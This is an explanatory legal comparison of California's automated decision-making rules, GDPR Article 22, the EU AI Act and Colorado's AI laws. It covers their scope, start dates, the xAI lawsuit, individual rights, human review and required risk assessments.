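# California's automated decision rules compared with GDPR Article 22, the EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law

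## What are these laws, and which of them apply now?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to influence decisions that a person then approves. Employers use it to rank job applicants, lenders use it to score borrowers, and landlords use it to screen tenants. The software may be a simple formula or a model trained on thousands of past cases, and applicants often do not know it was used. The European Union, California and Colorado have all written rules for these decisions.

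These rules come from five legal texts. The European ones are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the high-risk part of the EU AI Act. California has a set of regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Colorado passed Senate Bill (SB) 24-205 in 2024 and its replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026. As of early December 2026, only the GDPR rule fully applies. The California duties and SB 26-189 start on 1 January 2027, and the AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027.

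### Purpose and reach

The GDPR is the EU's general law on personal data. It binds "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process such data, whatever their size. A hospital, a town council and a two-person shop are all controllers. So is a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. The main exceptions are private household use and police work, which has its own directive. Article 22 concerns "solely automated" decisions, meaning those in which no person plays a meaningful part.

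The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, follows the model of product-safety law. It sorts AI systems by the danger they pose and sets heavy duties for high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, which uses the system to decide about people, has fewer duties. Public authorities can be either providers or deployers. The Act applies to organizations of any size, although smaller firms get some relief on paperwork.

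California's rules belong to privacy law. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents rights over the information that businesses hold about them, and the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, which now also calls itself CalPrivacy) writes the regulations under it. The ADMT rules therefore bind only companies that the CCPA already covers. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a company is not covered if it stays below all three of the statute's thresholds: annual gross revenue of roughly $28 million (the state has not published the exact figure for 2027), the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households a year, and half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The second threshold counts only people whose information the business buys, sells or shares, not everyone in its files, so it is harder to reach than it sounds. Government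 bodies and most nonprofits are outside the CCPA.

Colorado's SB 24-205 was instead meant to prevent discrimination. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, summarise as discriminatory treatment or impact based on protected characteristics such as race or sex. SB 26-189 dropped that aim for a more modest one, requiring organisations to tell people when software has influenced an important decision and giving people some recourse if the decision goes against them.

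The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) still applies broadly. It covers any "person doing business in Colorado" that develops or deploys the technology, with no minimum revenue or customer count. Zweifel-Keegan notes that this includes nonprofits. Colorado's law would probably cover a landlord with forty flats who screens tenants by algorithm, while California's rules probably would not. Its protections extend to employees and job applicants who live in Colorado, and to people elsewhere whose access to an opportunity in the state is at stake.

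Colorado's SB 26-189 has large exceptions. Insurers already subject to the state's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Health plans, and health-care providers operating from within the state, are exempt from most of its duties if they are covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. Neither exception extends to hiring. Whether the law applies to public bodies is less clear than under the GDPR. SB 26-189 lists public benefits among the areas it covers, but it does not define "doing business", a phrase that does not obviously describe a benefits office.

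### Start dates in Europe and California

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 still has its original wording, but the European Commission has proposed amending it.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. A stand-alone system is software such as a CV-ranking tool, rather than AI inside a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. The systems that matter most for jobs, loans and benefits are stand-alone, so the 2027 date applies to them.

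According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, the agency first invited comments on California's regulations in February 2023, formally proposed them in November 2024 and revised the proposal in May 2025. Its board adopted the regulations on 24 July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews agency rules, approved them on 22 September.

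California's regulations came into force on 1 January 2026, but some duties start later. Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions (California's term for those on finance and lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare) have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*. The duty to carry out risk assessments began when the regulations came into force, and the first filings to the agency are due by 1 April 2028. California does not appear to have changed these dates since. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for the ADMT rules.

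### How Colorado replaced its own law

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024 but warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper innovation. Within a month he, Attorney General Philip Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said jointly that they wanted to revise it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses these statements against the state in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), along with Weiser's remark in August 2025 that the bill was "really problematic".

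Colorado's original AI law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Polis called a special session of the legislature in August 2025, partly to repair the law, but legislators could not agree on how. They instead postponed the start to 30 June 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). A working group that Polis convened that autumn drew up recommendations for a replacement. Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the bill passed both houses by overwhelming majorities. The new law removed the duties to prevent discrimination and to assess systems in advance.

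Under the signed text, most of SB 26-189, including its repeal of SB 24-205, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Read literally, this means SB 24-205 had not yet been repealed when it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. This seems to have mattered little in practice, since a court order was already blocking enforcement. Zweifel-Keegan describes SB 24-205 as "never implemented".

### The xAI lawsuit

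That order came from a lawsuit that xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, filed against Weiser on 9 April 2026 in the federal district court in Denver. SB 24-205 was then less than three months from taking effect, and no replacement bill existed.

xAI's leading argument was about free speech. The law told developers to guard against algorithmic discrimination, but its definition left out some uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". To comply, xAI argued, it would have to work out which kinds of unequal treatment Colorado disliked and which it favoured, and then change Grok's answers to match. The First Amendment does not allow a state to compel speech in that way. The company also objected that the law followed Colorado residents wherever an AI system affected them, and so regulated conduct in other states in breach of the Commerce Clause. It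 called key terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" too vague to obey. Finally, it argued that the diversity exception denied equal protection of the laws.

The federal government joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a case against state regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) made two equal protection arguments. It argued first that the law compelled discrimination, because a company that must monitor its system for unequal outcomes and correct them will end up adjusting it by race and sex. "Demographic calibration" then becomes the standard for compliance, according to the federal complaint reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The department also argued that the law's diversity exception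 authorised discrimination outright. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) quotes the government as saying that the law "expressly authorizes intentional differential treatment".

The second step looks weaker when the exception is read in full. As Cooper and colleagues quote it, the exception covered only systems whose sole purpose was "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" for those ends. That wording concerns who is invited to apply, and it falls short of permitting a choice among applicants by race. The first step does not depend on the exception, and it raises the harder question of whether a duty to prevent unequal results can be met without considering race or sex.

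Colorado has not answered either complaint on the merits. Instead, it joined a request to put everything on hold, which the magistrate judge granted on 27 April (Chung, 2026, *Minute Order*). Weiser may not begin enforcement or an investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily ban enforcement. xAI has yet to apply for the injunction and must do so within 28 days of the final adoption of rules under SB 24-205 or its replacement. The order has the effect of "blocking" the law, as McDermott puts it, but the judge decided no constitutional question.

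The order expressly covers any law replacing SB 24-205 that the legislature passed in the same session, which includes SB 26-189. Cooper and colleagues describe a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order doesn't name whom it protects, so it isn't limited to that company. Unless the court changes the order, SB 26-189 will take effect on 1 January 2027 with its only enforcer unable to act on early violations by anyone.

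How long this lasts depends on when Weiser adopts the rules. Under the order, xAI's filing deadline runs from that date. If Weiser adopts them on the last permitted day, 1 January 2027, xAI will have until 29 January to file. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline at 11 June 2026, apparently counting from the signing of the new law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, current to 16 November, shows no injunction motion and no ruling.

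It is uncertain how much of the case will be left by then. McDermott expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge SB 26-189 too. But the replacement omits the duty to prevent discrimination and the diversity exception, which the equal protection argument targeted. Objections to compelled disclosure and to the law's reach outside Colorado could survive. xAI may also have trouble showing that the new law affects it. The law excludes general chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions (Colorado's term for the decisions its laws cover, including those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and essential government services) and their terms of use forbid using them for such decisions.

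### Colorado's unfinished rules

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what organisations must disclose after an adverse decision and how people can exercise their rights. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a deadline of 13 July 2026 for informal comments, draft rules on 11 August and a public hearing on 26 October. A revised version of the August draft came out on 6 October. By early December there was no public report of final rules.

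In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the obligations start no sooner than twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office kept the January date and said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw reasonably objects that this statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also asked for more time at the hearing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

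### Could Washington override the states?

The Justice Department's intervention in Denver was part of a wider campaign. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised SB 24-205 by name and told the department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, but Cooper and colleagues found no such list at the end of April. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do that.

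In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the ban would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models". California's ADMT rules and most of SB 26-189 target the use of software by employers, lenders and others, so they would probably survive. Colorado's documentation duties for developers are more likely to be overridden.

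A Senate draft from September may go further. It would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to stop the release of unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Much would depend on what counts as an "AI law", because both states define ADMT by the processing of personal data and the use of computation, and a system need not be AI to qualify. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of bills on the industry that month. Neither of the two drafts discussed here had changed the January start in either state when Zweifel-Keegan's article appeared on 20 November.

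| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Adopted; duties postponed | 2 December 2027 |
| California ADMT rules | In force since 1 January 2026; compliance not yet due | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Replaced by SB 26-189; never enforced | None (last set for 30 June 2026) |
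| Colorado SB 26-189 | Signed; final rules pending, enforcement on hold | 1 January 2027 |

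## What can a person do about an automated decision?

California lets some people refuse an automated decision before a business makes it, while Colorado's SB 26-189 mainly helps people after a decision has gone against them. Article 22 of the GDPR bans most solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, so people don't have to object to be protected.

### Notice before the decision

California requires businesses to give people a "pre-use notice" no later than when they collect the information they plan to process with automated decision-making technology (CPPA, 2026). A business that already holds the information for another purpose must give notice before using it this way. The notice must name the specific decision, because a phrase like "to make a significant decision" is too vague. It must also explain which categories of information affect the output, how the business uses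 that output, and how it will make the decision for people who opt out. Businesses may leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken security or help fraudsters.

Business groups complained that people would not read a notice with at least seven separate explanations, according to the CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects the agency's replies to comments. The agency answered that people need this information to decide whether to opt out. The complaint still has some merit because a business may include the notice in the general privacy notice it already gives when it collects data.

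Colorado's SB 26-189 requires much less. Deployers must give clear notice that they use ADMT in the decision, with instructions for finding out more. A prominent link near an application form is enough, and the notice need not describe how the system works. In Europe, Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require controllers to disclose solely automated decisions, the logic behind them and their likely consequences. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require deployers of most stand-alone high-risk systems to tell people about their use, even if the systems only assist a human decision-maker.

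### California's opt-out

A business must offer at least two ways to opt out. If it deals with people online, it must include an opt-out link in the pre-use notice. It cannot make people open an account or prove their identity to opt out. If someone opts out before processing begins, the business must not start. If they opt out later, it has 15 business days to stop and must pass the request on to its contractors. The opt-out rule does not require the business to undo a decision it has already made.

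The right to opt out has three exceptions. The widest lets a business offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider whatever the person submits and have authority to change the decision. Because the business chooses which to offer, a large landlord can screen every applicant by algorithm as long as rejected applicants can appeal, and applicants cannot insist that a person read their file from the start.

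One commenter asked the CPPA to keep the opt-out even where a business offers an appeal. The agency refused, citing flexibility for businesses. Another commenter wanted only a right of appeal after an adverse decision, as in Colorado's SB 24-205. The agency refused that too, because the CCPA directs it to write rules on opt-out rights. The two answers seem somewhat inconsistent, since any business that offers an appeal ends up close to the appeal-only rule the second commenter wanted. The agency also said that the appeal exception addresses cases where a business could not involve a person when the decision was made but could afterwards, though the regulation contains no such condition.

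Employers and schools have another exception to the opt-out for hiring and admission. It applies if they use the ADMT solely to assess how well someone would perform at work or on a course, and if the ADMT works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. They do not have to offer an appeal in return, so a CV-screening tool can reject an applicant who could not opt out and has no right to a human review. The agency justifies the exception on the grounds that an opt-out may not be feasible for something like same-day work. That would justify an exception for urgent hiring, but this one also covers a graduate scheme that recruits over several months.

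The remaining exception applies, on the same two conditions, to software that an employer uses solely to allocate work or set pay. It does not cover promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal, for which the employer must offer either an opt-out or an appeal. The agency doubted that any business dismisses so many people in a day that an opt-out would be unworkable.

An earlier draft allowed employers to use these work-related exceptions only if they had evaluated the tool and adopted policies and training to keep it accurate and fair. The agency removed those requirements to simplify compliance, according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. One commenter warned that an employer could now simply declare its tool non-discriminatory. The agency replied, correctly as a matter of law, that the tool must actually meet the standard. But a rejected applicant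 has little means of checking whether it does.

### Article 22: a ban with three exceptions

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Europe's data protection authorities interpreted this as a general ban in their joint 2018 guidelines, although the wording could also mean a right to object, which would apply only when someone used it. The Court of Justice also interpreted it as a ban in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring.

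The structure of GDPR Article 22 supports reading it as a prohibition. It allows significant decisions to be made solely by automated means only in listed situations, one of which is explicit consent. If companies could automate until someone objected, they would have no reason to seek consent first. A European lender therefore needs a legal ground before it automates such a decision, whereas a Californian business may go ahead until someone opts out.

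The other two grounds are that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person and that EU or national law authorises it. A controller relying on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would state that solely automated decisions are permitted on the same three grounds, and would let a controller rely on the contract ground even if a human could have made the decision.

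The change to the contract ground would matter more in practice. Under the authorities' guidelines, automation is not "necessary" if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A person can assess almost any loan application, so a strict reading leaves lenders little room to rely on this ground. One objection to the Commission's wording is that it would let a company treat its own preference for automation as a necessity, though people would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The objection to the other change is that a rule phrased as a permission is easier to stretch than one phrased as a right.

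Member states have moved partway towards the critics. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), its presidency's compromise draft of 21 May, restores the language of a right in the explanatory recital. Under that recital, a controller may still automate a decision that a human could have made, but should use the least intrusive automated method when several work equally well. The draft was a basis for negotiation among governments, and the European Parliament must also agree before Article 22 can change.

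### Colorado's separate opt-out

SB 26-189 contains no opt-out, but the Colorado Privacy Act, which has applied since July 2023, gives residents one from some profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. They can opt out when a business uses profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on housing or insurance. Under the state's rules, a business must honour the request if the decision is fully automated or if a person merely looks over the result. It may refuse if someone meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the power to change the outcome.

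The opt-out right has large gaps because the Act does not protect people acting as employees or job applicants, and it exempts financial institutions that the federal financial-privacy law covers. A tenant may be able to opt out, but a job applicant cannot, and neither can most people applying to a bank for a loan. SB 26-189 does not require deployers to mention the opt-out right in their notices, as SB 24-205 would have.

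### Explanations

In the leading European case on explanations, an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The agency did not properly explain the result. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

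Handing over the algorithm or a detailed account of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible, as Clark Hill's *How to Explain Automated Decisions* (2025) notes. The Court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Someone who learns that one missed payment made the difference can check that record and dispute it if it is wrong.

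A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access.

California gives people a right to "access ADMT". On request, a business must explain in plain language why it used the technology, how the system processed the person's information to produce its output, and how that output affected the decision. The business has 45 days to respond, or 90 if it gives reasons for the delay. The right applies even when an exception lets the business refuse an opt-out, so a rejected job applicant can use it. But the business may withhold trade secrets without first submitting them to a regulator or court.

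The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment of 27 February 2025 seems at most to have shaped the wording of California's standard for explanations. The CPPA's *Notice of Modifications to Text of Proposed Regulations* (2025) listed it that May among the documents the agency had relied on. The revised draft required an explanation that enables the person to understand how the system used their information, which resembles the Court's test. However, the CPPA does not cite the judgment in its reasons for the access rule. It points to the CCPA, which already required "meaningful information about the logic", a phrase also found in the GDPR. The same revision added the trade-secret exception, which goes against the judgment.

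Californians also have to know that they can ask. The agency's first draft required a notice after an adverse decision. According to Clark Hill, that notice would have covered the use of ADMT, how to get more information and any route of appeal. The agency dropped the requirement to reduce the number of notices, reasoning that the pre-use notice already covers people's rights. Someone who skipped the pre-use notice months earlier may never learn that software was involved in the decision.

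Under Colorado's SB 26-189, a deployer must describe an adverse decision, the part ADMT played in it and the person's rights within 30 days of the decision. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used. A deployer that withholds a trade secret must say that it has withheld information. The earlier SB 24-205 would also have required the principal reasons for the decision. SB 26-189 does not expressly require them, although the attorney general's rules could clarify what a useful description must contain.

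Article 86 of the AI Act will cover decisions that the GDPR does not. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a stand-alone high-risk system, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

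It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 of the EU AI Act before December 2027. The postponement covers the chapter on high-risk systems, while Article 86 is in the chapter on remedies, which had a general start date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed. A deployer could argue that until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and it owes no explanation. Until a court rules on this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

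### Correcting the data

An explanation may reveal that the system used a false record. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. California also gives people this right, with more detailed rules on proof. A person's word may be enough if the business got the information from someone else and has no documents to support it. The business must also make sure that new data from a broker does not restore the error, and it must either name its source or tell the source about the mistake.

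Colorado's SB 26-189 lets people correct inaccurate data after an adverse decision, but it does not require deployers to correct opinions, predictions or scores. For example, a tenant could have a wrongly recorded eviction removed but could not use the same right to change the risk score based on it. Correcting data does not by itself reverse a decision under any of these laws, so the person may still need someone to review the case.

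### Human review

In the EU, people have a right to human intervention in solely automated decisions that Article 22 permits on grounds of contract or consent. The intervention must be meaningful and not "a token gesture", according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance*, which summarises Dutch guidance on designing such reviews. California sets similar standards for the reviewer, but only if the business chooses to offer an appeal.

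Colorado's first law, SB 24-205, would have let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. A deployer could have refused an appeal only if the appeal was not in the person's best interest, for instance because delay might endanger their life. The second law, SB 26-189, instead offers human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Technical feasibility depends on whether a company can provide a review, while commercial reasonableness also depends on the cost. A small landlord could easily reread three rejected applications. An employer that rejects 50,000 people a year might argue that it cannot afford to review every rejection, which would weaken the right where companies rely on automation most.

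The new law, SB 26-189, is stricter about the quality of human review than SB 24-205, which did not define the term. The reviewer must have training, consider the relevant primary evidence, have the power to override the decision, and not simply default to the system's output. The statute sets no deadline for the review, whereas California gives a business 45 days to answer an appeal, extendable to 90.

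### Does human review correct errors?

Recent experiments suggest that people often follow bad algorithmic advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. Participants who used no AI or an unbiased one chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one racial group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Some could still be swayed by the AI even when they thought its recommendations were poor.

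The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a similar problem among professionals in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). In an experiment on hiring and lending decisions, 1,400 people in Italy and Germany received recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or one that discriminated. The two groups were equally likely to follow the recommendations.

Neither experiment tested an appeal. Participants saw the advice before anyone had complained, whereas an appeal reviewer has a complaint and perhaps new evidence, so appeals might catch more errors. But the reviewer usually works for the organisation that made the decision and already knows the result. The studies cast most doubt on reviews where someone only checks the system's recommendation. They give some support to Colorado's requirement to look at primary evidence and California's requirement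 to consider what the person submits, though neither shows that these safeguards are enough.

| Law | Before the decision | Explanation | Correction | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Notice; ban on solely automated decisions, with three exceptions | Yes, on request | Yes | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| EU AI Act | Notice from December 2027; no opt-out | Article 86; start date unclear | No separate right | No individual right to request it |
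| California ADMT rules | Detailed notice; opt-out with three exceptions | Yes, on request | Yes, under the general CCPA rules | Only if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (never enforced) | Notice, including of the Privacy Act opt-out | Principal reasons after an adverse decision | Yes | On appeal, if technically feasible |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Short notice; no opt-out | ADMT's role, within 30 days of an adverse decision | Yes, but not of scores or predictions | If commercially reasonable |
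| Colorado Privacy Act | Opt-out from profiling; excludes workers and job applicants | General right of access to personal data | Yes | No separate right |

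## What must organisations assess beforehand, and who enforces the rules?

The rights to notice, explanation and review help only the people who use them, but California and the EU also require organisations to assess software for harm before using it on anyone. Colorado wrote a similar duty into SB 24-205 and then dropped it, though its privacy law still requires an assessment for some profiling.

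### California's risk assessment

California requires risk assessments for many activities besides the use of ADMT. A business must also assess the risks before it sells or shares personal information, or processes sensitive information such as health data, except for routine payroll and benefits work. The duty covers software that infers the performance, health or reliability of workers, students or job applicants from systematic observation, or infers such traits from someone's presence in a sensitive place such as a clinic. It also covers the use of personal information to train facial-recognition tools or ADMT for significant decisions. A company that monitors warehouse staff with software may therefore have to do an assessment even if the software never affects anyone's pay or job.

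The business must write a report stating its specific purpose for processing personal information, the minimum information it needs, how long it will keep that information and who else will receive it. For ADMT, the report must also describe the system's logic, including its assumptions and limits, and how the business will use the output. The assessment must identify the benefits of the processing and the harms to privacy, which can include unlawful discrimination, lost economic opportunities and distress. Staff who take part in the processing must contribute, and the business may also consult outside experts or consumer groups. Someone who helps decide whether the processing goes ahead must approve the assessment.

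The business must then decide whether the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits to the person, the business, other stakeholders and the public. The November 2024 draft barred a business from going ahead if the risks outweighed the benefits. The CPPA replaced that ban with a statement that the goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit such processing. The new wording follows the CCPA, but it leaves a business to weigh its own gains against other people's privacy, with no clear consequence if it proceeds after finding that the risks are greater. The agency also dropped a duty to report whether the business had evaluated its ADMT. Policies and training to prevent discrimination are now only an example of safeguards a business may consider.

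Businesses must assess new processing before it starts. For processing that began before 2026 and continues, they have until 31 December 2027, so an employer could use an old CV-screening tool for almost all of 2027 without assessing it. Businesses must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a change that increases the harm or weakens a safeguard. They must keep each assessment for five years or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer.

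Few outsiders will read the full reports. FPF's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025) explains that a business must submit them only if the CPPA or the attorney general asks, and it then has 30 days to do so. By 1 April 2028, the business must also tell the CPPA how many assessments it conducted in 2026 and 2027, for which activities, and which categories of information they involved. An executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the business conducted the assessments. Later filings are due on 1 April after any year in which the business conducts an assessment.

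### Europe's assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. This includes systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, when the results are used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The decision need not be solely automated, so a lender may have to carry out an assessment even if a loan officer makes the final choice and Article 22 therefore does not apply.

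The controller must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. It must review the assessment when the risk changes, but has no fixed review schedule and no general duty to file or publish the assessment. If a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing begins. The authority has up to eight weeks to give advice, or 14 in complex cases, and can forbid the processing. This is the only assessment compared here that can require a regulator's involvement before the use begins. However, the controller judges the remaining risk itself, so an assessment that understates it may never reach the authority.

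From December 2027, Article 9 of the AI Act will also require providers of stand-alone high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. They must also test the system against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and may market it only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Providers of hiring and credit systems check their own compliance, and authorities can ask for the documentation.

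The EU AI Act requires fewer deployers to carry out an assessment. *Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants is not covered.

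Deployers covered by Article 27 of the EU AI Act must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what harm those groups could suffer. They must also explain who will oversee the system and how they will respond if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must complete this assessment before first use, update it when the facts change, and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but Article 27 does not itself forbid use after a bad result.

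The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now lets deployers cross-refer to their GDPR impact assessment, or copy relevant parts of it, when they write the one on fundamental rights. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by the civil-society group ECNL, welcomes the survival of the rights assessment, which some companies wanted to abolish. The group had feared that GDPR assessments would in effect replace it, and objects that those are unpublished and do not cover fundamental rights comprehensively. Publication is also limited for the rights assessments required by Article 27, since only public authorities must put a summary in the EU's database.

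The EU AI Act has a large exemption for older systems. If a system is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. ECNL expects providers to rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. A bank could use an unchanged 2027 scoring model for years without a rights assessment under the Act, though the GDPR would still require one. California gives existing systems more time but does not exempt them.

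### What Colorado removed

The duty of reasonable care in SB 24-205 covered known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would have needed a risk management programme modelled on a recognised framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They would have had to assess each high-risk system every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment would have had to cover the risk of discrimination, the steps taken against it, the data and the system's performance. A company that met these requirements would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt from the programme and the assessments.

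SB 26-189 keeps the documentation requirements. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, what its known limits and risks are, and how to monitor it, and must give notice of material updates. Developers must keep their records for at least three years after creating them, and deployers for at least three years after each decision. Neither has to test the system for discrimination.

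One argument for the removal is cost. Yearly assessments take staff and legal advice, and even a company with 60 employees would have had to pay for them. Critics also found the "reasonable care" standard vague because it did not specify how large a gap in approval rates between two groups a lender could accept. The legal presumption only partly resolved this. Existing discrimination law still applies, so companies have a reason to test their systems even without a separate duty.

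The main argument against Colorado dropping testing is that harm may come to light only after it has happened. A rejected tenant sees only their own rejection, so they cannot tell that the same tool turns away one ethnic group twice as often as another. The new documentation duty may not help much, because it covers only "known" limitations and risks, so a developer that never looks for discrimination has less to disclose than one that tests carefully. The vagueness of SB 24-205 was a good reason to write a clearer standard, but it does not explain why Colorado dropped testing altogether. The cost argument is stronger, at least for smaller companies.

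The Colorado Privacy Act still requires an assessment for profiling that carries a reasonably foreseeable risk of, for example, unfair treatment, unlawful disparate impact or financial injury. If a company profiles people for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the state's rules require it to update the assessment every year, including an evaluation of fairness and disparate impact. The attorney general can demand to see the assessment. These requirements preserve part of what SB 24-205 would have required, but the Act excludes workers, job applicants and most banks.

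### One lender's credit-scoring system

An online lender that uses a machine-learning system to score loan applicants in Germany, California and Colorado could keep one file describing the system's purpose, data, logic, output and security. The US law firm Littler notes that a GDPR assessment would cover much of the same information as California's. Under the California rules, a business can reuse an assessment it made for another purpose if it adds whatever is missing. The rules also repeat, almost word for word, an example from the Code of Colorado Regulations about mailing birthday coupons to children, which suggests that the CPPA wanted the two states' assessments to be compatible.

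The lender could also test how often the system wrongly rejects people from different groups, and use the results in its GDPR assessment, its two AI Act assessments and the part of its California report that covers discrimination. The European Union made such tests easier in 2026 by letting providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias and they meet conditions on security and deletion.

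The conclusions are harder to reuse. Under the GDPR, the lender must show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, while California lets it weigh its own benefits against the risks. The lender might therefore justify the system in California by showing that it reduces losses from bad loans, but fail in Germany because a model using less data would work as well. For the AI Act's rights assessment, the lender must add the affected groups, the period of use and the complaint arrangements. Because it built the system, it is also a provider under that Act and must carry out the continuing risk management required by Article 9. California requires a named approver, a recorded decision on whether to proceed and the executive's declaration.

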